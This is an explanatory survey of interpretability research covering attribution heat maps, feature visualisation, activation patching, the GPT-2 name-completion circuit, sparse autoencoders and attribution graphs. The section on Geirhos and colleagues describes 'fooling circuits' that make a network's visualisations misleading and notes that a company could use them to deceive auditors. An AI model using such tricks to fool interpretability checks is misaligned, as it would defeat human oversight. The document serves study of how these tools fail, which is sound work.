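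The idea of the proof fits into an example with one input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Completeness then requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for each of these functions:

| f(x) | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | output rises |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | no change |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | output falls |

The functions differ near 1, where the user wants to know how they behave, but bends further away offset that difference in the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a function with both. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect, as with the XOR network at (1, 1). Yet people do read scores that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of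 cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem shows how little a user can infer from the scores of integrated gradients and SHAP, both of which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

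The theorem shows that misleading networks exist in the worst case, but not that training tends to produce them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, they proved that under a suitable baseline the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each, they trained 10 networks, took 20 test examples, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

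The image results are weaker evidence against heat maps than they seem, because the researchers tested single pixels, while people usually judge whole regions of a heat map. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of inputs.

The methods still have several uses. If the model is linear, all the methods in the experiments recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change to an input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it. Integrated gradients still divides up the difference from a stated baseline, as it is defined to do. And anybody who can run the network can answer the original questions directly, by changing the input many times and recording the output. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a watermark of 10 pixels and a network whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with a probability above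 90% and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that have to vary together, so this approach is better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search.

### Synthetic images that show the wrong thing

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the faithfulness of feature visualisation by building networks whose units produce misleading synthetic images but behave normally on photographs.

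Their first method adds what they call a fooling circuit. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained a third unit, E, to give 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is easy to learn, because feature visualisation starts from noise and its images never look like photographs along the way. The rest of the circuit amounts to

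B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but anyone who visualises it gets a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, giving every unit the picture for a different label. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.49% of the time. They also changed the circuit slightly so that units' pictures showed the Mona Lisa.

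The second method needs no detector for synthetic images, because feature visualisation usually drives units far beyond the activations that photographs cause. The researchers added units with a strongly negative bias, which stay at 0 for natural images and switch on only in that extreme range. The visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

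A company could in principle use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues thought this rarely plausible, and mainly wanted to show that a unit's picture can be independent of its behaviour on photographs. They then looked for signs of the same problem in an unaltered Inception-V1. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats were about as similar to the synthetic image for "cat" as to photographs of pizzas. It rose only in the last third.

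Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that synthetic images reach the final units by a different route from photographs. A unit might still respond to the pattern shown in its synthetic image when that pattern occurs in a photograph. They also checked only the last-layer units of one network.

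Their theoretical result is more general. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the unit's activation for a new input can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same is true of a weighted sum of two inputs. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, then 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The researchers found a full guarantee only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

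### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

A picture without these guarantees could still be useful to people, so some researchers have tested how well people can use such pictures. Geirhos and colleagues cite four studies from 2020 to 2024 as evidence that synthetic images carry some information but people often struggle to make sense of them. In one of these, Borowski and colleagues (2021) compared synthetic images with natural photographs that strongly activate the same unit. People predicted what else would activate the unit better with the photographs.

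Real examples can be more informative than calculated images, and a case that Leavitt and Morcos take from Ferenc Huszár suggests one reason why. If a unit responds to images of random static, the calculated "best" image for it may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Real examples would show the static. But an adversary can manipulate the choice of examples too, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

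The results for heat maps are no better. Leavitt and Morcos describe two experiments. In a 2017 study of a network that answered questions about images, people who saw heat maps predicted the network's behaviour no better than people who didn't. In a 2020 study, heat maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images.

### Neurons that respond to what is missing

A heat map can mark only what is in the image, but an output may also depend on what is not there. Some failures come more from this limit than from unfaithfulness. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence, and say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. An image classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by the dog's own features and partly by the absence of a snout typical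 of other breeds.

A unit can encode the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight on a detector for that concept and something else keeps it active when the concept is missing. In the XOR network, for example, the output is 1 at (1, 0), and switching on x2 lowers it to 0, so the output encodes the absence of x2 when x1 is on. But integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because x2 is the same in the input and the baseline. The resulting map doesn't show that the output depends on x2 staying off.

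For a related reason, feature visualisation doesn't show what must be absent for a unit to activate strongly. An image that maximises the unit's activation will contain as little as possible of whatever suppresses it.

Hesse and colleagues propose a remedy for each kind of picture. For heat maps, they also explain the "Irish setter" score on photographs of other things, such as spaniels, where the suppressing concept is present and should get a negative score. For synthetic images, they search for the input that minimizes the unit's activation before the ReLU. They tested both remedies on a small network they built by hand to imitate a motion detector in the fruit fly. One of its outputs responds to rightward motion and is suppressed by leftward motion. Only the modified pictures revealed the suppression.

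Neither remedy requires new software. Researchers had already minimised activations and computed maps for the "wrong" label, but for other purposes. Hesse and colleagues also report that ImageNet classifiers rely on absences, and that accounting for them helps remove biases. They caution that heat maps are noisy, so a negative score alone doesn't prove that a unit encodes an absence. A method that discards minus signs, as the original gradient maps did, would hide the effect completely.

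### Heat maps as a way to find suspects

These failures are still a warning to people who study mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites both the randomisation tests and the manipulated images as evidence that a method can produce compelling structure that is only weakly linked to the network's computation. But few of the critics want to abandon the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue that an interpretability method doesn't have to test a hypothesis if it suggests one that researchers can test in another way.

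The main argument for using heat maps as a screening tool is that they are quick to compute. A plain gradient map takes one backward pass, so a researcher can look through thousands of them for anything odd, such as a bright watermark on an X-ray. This kind of screening raised the suspicion that the question-sorting network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. To check, a researcher could replace the name in many questions and see whether the network sorts them differently. To test the watermark, they could add it to X-rays that lack it, remove it from those that have it, and compare the outputs. Testing every possible cue this way would take too much work, but it is feasible for one that a heat map has already flagged.

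Checking a suspicion raised by a heat map requires measuring the network's behaviour. A second heat map isn't enough, because it can rest on the same faulty assumption as the first. If the suspicion is false, testing it wastes only some time. A cue that the map misses is more serious, because nobody will think to test it. An input with a score of zero can still affect the output, and so can the absence of a concept, which the map can't show. A heat map without suspicious regions is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use spurious cues.

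## How a mechanistic explanation traces computation

Adding a watermark to X-rays can show that the watermark changes a network's diagnosis, but not what happens between the pixels and the output. Explaining that requires an account of the parts in between. Philosophers of science developed a theory of this kind of explanation, called mechanistic explanation, largely with biology and neuroscience in mind, and some have applied it to neural networks.

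### Parts, activities and organisation

In this theory, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), counts units, layers, circuits and patterns of activation among a network's possible parts, and operations such as applying a ReLU among its activities. In the small XOR network, the parts are h1 and h2, and their activities are adding up the inputs and setting negative totals to zero. They are organised so that both units read the same inputs and the output subtracts twice h2 from h1. Swapping the two output weights would leave the hidden units working as before, but the network would no longer compute XOR.

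A part of a mechanism can itself be a mechanism with smaller parts. Researchers stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach a level that nobody in their field needs explained. For neural networks, that level is usually arithmetic, and few people who study them ask how a chip multiplies.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe three activities that biologists use to discover mechanisms and that also work on neural networks. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers think they have learned, to see whether it behaves the same way.

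The main example is the study of curve detectors by Chris Olah's group. The researchers made synthetic images for the units in the first five convolutional layers of the classifier Inception-V1 and sorted the units into families, such as units for lines and units for curves. They then traced the weights back from the curve units to the input. Simple edge detectors fed into units for short lines, which fed into units for longer lines and slight curves, which fed into the curve units. The group also drew artificial curves and found that varying their colour and filling made no difference, which ruled out the hypothesis that the curve units responded to a few particular curved objects. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand to reproduce this sequence, and its units responded to test images much as the originals did.

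The synthetic images only suggested where to look in this study. The argument uses evidence from the weights, the artificial curves and the rebuilt network, so it doesn't depend on whether the images are faithful.

Kästner and Crook argue that knowledge of this kind can reveal failures before they happen. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A heat map would highlight the label without explaining why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and implies that other labels should cause similar ones.

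Rabiza calls an account of a neural network a "mechanism sketch", which describes what the parts do and leaves out what they are made of. This is a reply to the strict philosophical objection that a network isn't a mechanism at all, because it is mathematics that can run on many kinds of hardware, and on some accounts a mechanistic explanation has to include every causally relevant physical detail. A sketch seems enough for most purposes, because the same network gives essentially the same outputs on different chips.

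The theory also helps exclude a complete log of a network's calculations from the definition of mechanistic explanation, which was otherwise hard to do. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner accept that a language model can be described completely as one giant mathematical function, but deny that this description alone explains what the model does. It doesn't identify the parts that matter for a given behaviour or describe how they are organised.

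### Why researchers intervene

Millière and Buckner rely on an account of causation called interventionism. In this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Biologists apply the same idea when they disable a gene or block a receptor to find out what it contributes.

Observation alone can mislead, because a part may carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Suppose the small network had a third hidden unit, h3, with the same incoming weights and bias as h2 but a weight of 0 in the output. Its activation would be above zero exactly when both inputs are on, so an observer could use it to tell whether they are. But changing h3 to any value would not change the output, so intervening on the two units would distinguish h3 from h2 even though records of their activations can't.

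Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't show that the pond uses the word. They raise the same concern about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means knocking out a part of the network, usually by setting its activation to 0. The result can be hard to interpret, because 0 may be an unusual value for that part, and later layers may depend on its normal level. Researchers therefore often replace the activation with one the part had on another input.

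### Activation patching

Activation patching traces a model's computation in three runs. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers first run the model on this sentence and save its activations. They then run it on the same sentence about Germany, and the model outputs "Berlin". In the third run, they use the Germany sentence but replace one part's activation with the value saved from the first run. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, that part carries information about the country that the model uses to complete the sentence.

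The whole experiment on the small network fits in a table. The network runs on the input (1, 1), and the replacement values come from a run on (1, 0), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.

| Run on (1, 1) | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 replaced | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h1 replaced | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both replaced | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing h2 raises the output from 0 to 2, so h2 suppresses the answer when both inputs are on. Replacing h1 lowers the output to −1, so h1 pushes the output up. These results match the mechanistic account, including its prediction that the output would be 2 with h2 held at 0. The experiment would have refuted an account that swapped the roles of the two units.

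Replacing both h1 and h2 produces 1, the network's normal output for (1, 0), but replacing only one of them does not. The size of an effect also depends on which input supplies the new value. If (0, 0) supplies it instead of (1, 0), replacing h1 makes the output −2. No input could produce the combination in the second row, where h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, because h2 is always 1 when h1 is 2.

### How GPT-2 small completed a sentence

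In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used interventions like these to explain a behaviour of a real language model. They studied GPT-2 small, a version of a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. It was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, but the group knew of no larger attempt to trace a language model's natural behaviour from beginning to end. Researchers still use the result as a reference point.

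The task was to complete sentences like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that is left.

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Each of the 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones. It combines information from these tokens, called their "values", in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current token's list. A head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. The weights depend on how well a "query"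 computed at the current token matches a "key" computed at each token the head can draw from.

Each layer also contains a block of ordinary units, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's list separately.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", before the softmax. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and "Mary" had the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. It may have used a stricter measure, since a name can outscore the other name without outscoring every other token.)

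The circuit that Wang and colleagues described contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the token after the first "John" | copy in information about "John" from the token before |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | do the same job by attending to the token after the first "John" |
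| S-inhibition heads | the last token | pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" ("S" stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | the last token | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | the last token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | the last token | take over if the name movers are knocked out |

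The researchers found these groups in roughly the reverse order, starting at the output and looking at each step for earlier heads that affected the ones they had just found. Ordinary patching can't isolate these direct effects, because a change to one head also spreads through every later head. So they used a refinement called path patching. For each sentence, they made a second one with three unrelated names. They then replaced a head's output with its output on the second sentence, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination. If the score difference fell sharply, the route mattered.

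Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the score difference through their direct route to the output. On average they gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention. To test whether they copied names in general, the researchers worked out what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score difference. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less extreme, which reduces the loss when the predictions are wrong.

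Path patching to the name movers' queries identified four S-inhibition heads that make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position had the larger effect.

This position signal came from the duplicate token heads and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the names were different but the positions stayed the same, the effect was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. No one would have expected this from the simple procedure of crossing out names, and a heat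 map over the words of the sentence couldn't have shown it.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they knocked out all three name movers, eight other heads took over, and the score difference fell by only 5%. They guessed that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages spare capacity. Knockouts can therefore make a part seem dispensable even when it normally does most of a job.

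To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers knocked out every head outside it by setting each one to its average activation over the sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about who did what but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name belongs in that place. The circuit alone gave an average score difference 0.46 below the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the full model's average, which is different from completing 87% of the sentences correctly. The test left the MLPs untouched. The model failed at the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads aren't enough by themselves. Wang and colleagues' hardest tests also exposed gaps in the circuit.

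The account made a testable prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Inserting "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the text raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the experiment still tested the account because the result could have contradicted it.

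### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head is a large part, and it may do quite different jobs in other kinds of text. Single units are smaller but often no easier to describe, since many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network may track more properties than it has units by spreading each property over many units and using each unit for many properties.

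A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the one under study, and it rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the list of activations and b is a constant list. Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the units, and each f is the amount of that direction present, which is 0 or more. One layer of the autoencoder calculates the amounts from a, and another adds up the directions. Training adjusts both layers to make the following sum small:

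‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where â is the reconstruction. The first term punishes inaccuracy, and the second punishes the use of many directions at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the autoencoder which properties to look for. Researchers look at the directions afterwards and label them, usually by reading the passages of text in which each one is strongest.

The small network has too few units to need a dictionary, but it shows what one does. The hidden layer produces only three different lists, and two directions are enough to rebuild them:

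| Inputs on | (h1, h2) | Amount of (1, 0) | Amount of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| one | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The unit h1 is active whether one input is on or both are, but the dictionary has a separate direction for each case, and each case needs only that one. The autoencoder could calculate the amounts of the two directions as ReLU(h1 − 2·h2) and h2. The first formula contains the same subtraction the network uses to produce its output, so one of the dictionary's entries already gives the answer to XOR.

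Method papers call the entries of such a dictionary "features". Here the word means the direction inside the network, not the property of the input that the direction responds to.

Rabiza describes a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 units in a small language model. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion data points and obtained more than 4,000 features. Some were active on DNA sequences, others on legal language or Hebrew text. A human judge who examined features and single units, without being told which was which, found the features much easier to interpret than the units. Activating a feature artificially also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. The researchers could choose the level of detail by training autoencoders with fewer or more features.

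Others soon extracted millions of features from much larger models. Millière and Buckner mention one in Anthropic's Claude that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. They point out that researchers have no agreed way to check whether such features take part in the model's own computation.

### From a dictionary to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but a mechanistic explanation also has to show how those activations lead to activations elsewhere. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, presents a method for this that uses a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP's step in the computation. In the paper's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each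 feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Replacing every MLP with these features produces a "replacement model". The researchers built replacement models with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku. The small model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. This test was demanding because it used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

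Because a model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, Ameisen and colleagues made a corrected copy for each piece of text they studied. Wherever the features failed to reproduce an MLP's output, the researchers added the difference as an error term. If the MLP produced 5 and the features supplied 4.2, the error term would be 0.8. They also fixed the attention weights, and the divisors that keep activations in a normal range, at the values the original model had on that text. These corrections guarantee that the copy's outputs on that text exactly match the original's, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

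With these quantities fixed, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The later feature is active if the sum of all such contributions passes a threshold. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, leading from the words of the text to the predicted token. The error terms are also points, but they have only outgoing arrows because the method can't explain where they come from.

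Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph to the points and arrows that most influence the prediction. The usual setting removes about nine tenths of the points, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. For one text, in which the model had to write an acronym, light pruning left 236 points and a completeness score of 0.87, and the usual setting left 55 points and a score of 0.70. The score measures how much of the input to the important points comes from features still in the graph rather than from errors and removed points. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group, because none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

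### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the graphs traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Some early features respond to the last digits of the two numbers, and others to their approximate size. The calculation then follows several paths at once. On one path, a group of features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and one arrives at about 92. Near the output, these results combine to give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

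The features for pairs of digits are necessary for the same reason that XOR needs a hidden layer. Suppose a feature simply added up a contribution from each number and became active if the total was above zero. Call its total for 1 + 4 T(1, 4), and so on. Then

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right is too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network has to recognise particular combinations first and work out the sum from those.

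Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. They set the features in one group to the negative of their normal activations and recorded the effects on later groups and on the answer. Doing this to the features for a final 6 made the path for the last digit collapse but left the estimate of the size mostly unaffected. The model answered 98 with high confidence, which looks like the result of adding 9 to 9 for the last digit and keeping the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91. The researchers warned readers not to take such interpretations too literally. The experiment supports the claim that size and last digit take separate paths, but it gives much weaker support for any exact account of how each path works.

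They also tested the method more generally. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. When they made the same change to the original model and the corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later but differed considerably more over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

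All of these interventions kept the attention weights fixed, so the graphs show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. The reason for the movement was most of the explanation in Wang and colleagues' circuit, where the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name movers attend. The GPT-2 study has nearly the opposite gap, since it traced attention and left the MLPs unexplained.

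Each graph also covers only one piece of text. To find out which connections hold in general, Ameisen and colleagues looked directly at the weights between features, but many of the largest weights joined features that are never active together and so had no effect on the model. They then considered only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections between these features fit the scheme shown in the graph for 36 + 59.

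### Later work with attribution graphs

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later Anthropic released tools for making the graphs on models whose weights are public. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), claimed only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library, which also works with Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the graphs without writing code. A team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) has replicated and extended the work.

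*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, also uses sparse features and returns to the GPT-2 task. It studies the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, whereas the original circuit explained how the model answers correctly. The task suits this purpose because the model fails on some sentences, the answer is a single token that is easy to mark, and the researchers can compare their findings with the heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

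## Is the traced mechanism the right one?

Comparing new findings with the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small makes sense only if those heads are the right answer, or at least one of them. Critics have questioned this, both for GPT-2 and for mechanistic explanations in general. Some of their doubts concern particular tools, and others would apply to any account of what happens inside a network.

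### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One of these computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, and they searched it in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that made no errors on the test data. It then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose result follows from the gates before it. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

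For the algorithm-first search, they started from a recipe for computing XOR out of simpler gates and looked for units whose activations could stand for the results of those gates. To test a match, they copied these units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, made the corresponding change in the recipe, and compared the two outputs. The share of cases where the outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two recipes on this network and found 159 matches with a perfect score, with at least one for each recipe.

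Méloux and colleagues got these numbers without relaxing any of their criteria, which required circuits to make zero errors and matches to be perfectly accurate. The counts are probably too low, because they restricted the search. The circuit-first method ignored gates spread over several units, and in later experiments they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Increasing the number of units per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

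A small change to the XOR network used so far shows how several explanations can pass the same test. Replace h2 with two identical units, h2a and h2b, and let y = h1 − h2a − h2b. The outputs stay the same. Now suppose somebody proposes that the network computes "at least one input is on" in h1 and "both are on" somewhere else, and answers 1 if only the former is true. Count any output above 0.5 as a 1. To find out where the network computes "both are on", run it on (1, 1) and copy in values from (1, 0):

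| Replaced | y | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| h2a | 1 | 1 |
| h2b | 1 | 1 |
| h2a and h2b | 2 | 1 |

The proposal predicts a 1 in each case, so all three locations pass, as they do for every other pair of inputs. A harder test, in which h1 also gets its value from (1, 0), separates them. The prediction is still 1, and replacing both h2a and h2b gives 1, but replacing only h2a gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Some of the surplus explanations may therefore pass the first test only because it changes one thing at a time.

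Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. They did not test how many of their explanations would meet it. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one. Looser standards make the problem worse, because a mapping with unlimited flexibility can match almost any algorithm to a network.

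Language models are very different from these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. A perfect score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that no other explanation would score as well, though this result doesn't show that GPT-2 has thousands of equally good circuits for completing sentences with names.

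### Whether there has to be one right explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. It points out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, the best way to divide a network depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception.

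Pluralism works well for explanations that differ in their level of detail. In one account of the XOR network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and in another, h1 shows whether any input is on. The second account is a coarser version of the first.

It deals less well with the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They chose cases where the explanations had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but differed in algorithm or location. If h1 changes too, the claim that h2a does the job alone leads to a different prediction from the claim that h2a and h2b do it together, so at most one of them can be right.

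If two explanations make the same predictions for every possible intervention, there may be no way to distinguish them by experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But interpretability researchers have usually tried only a few interventions, so they can't tell whether two explanations are equivalent or one of them is wrong.

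### Results that depend on the experiment

Interventions can separate rival explanations only if their results are reliable, but those results depend on choices that have little to do with the network. In the XOR network, the effect of patching h1 depends on which input supplies the new value. Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda, who found that the results of patching language models also vary with how researchers alter the input and which metric they use.

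Whether an intervention appears to have an effect can depend on the metric. GPT-2 small's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. Suppose an intervention halves this difference to 1.78. The intervention has then removed half of the behaviour, as measured by the score difference. But the right name is still about six times as probable as the wrong one, so a count of correct answers would show no change.

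The same applies to claims about whole circuits. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a study in which a circuit's score depended on how the researchers knocked out the rest of the model, and could exceed the full model's score. The 87% figure for the GPT-2 circuit therefore depends partly on the choice to replace the other heads' activations with averages.

Other parts of a network may also make up for the one that a researcher removes, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, making the removed part look less important than it is. According to Hu and colleagues, this compensation varies from input to input, so averaging over more sentences doesn't remove the problem. Neuroscientists have found that an intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. When they briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, but if they destroy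 the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that can work without it.

Changing several parts together can help test whether a traced mechanism is the right one. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. Activity in the relevant area recovered quickly after researchers silenced one side of the brain, but not after they silenced both. The researchers had to compare the two results to see that each side could support the other.

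### From "this part matters" to "this part does X"

An intervention shows that a part matters to a behaviour, but researchers usually want to say what the part does. Hu and colleagues treat this as one of several gaps between a result and a claim about a mechanism, and propose a set of principles for closing them:

- Every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, so they should ask how much.
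- The choice of what to study, such as single units, heads or patterns across many units, is itself a hypothesis.
- The network may not use information that researchers can read off its activations.
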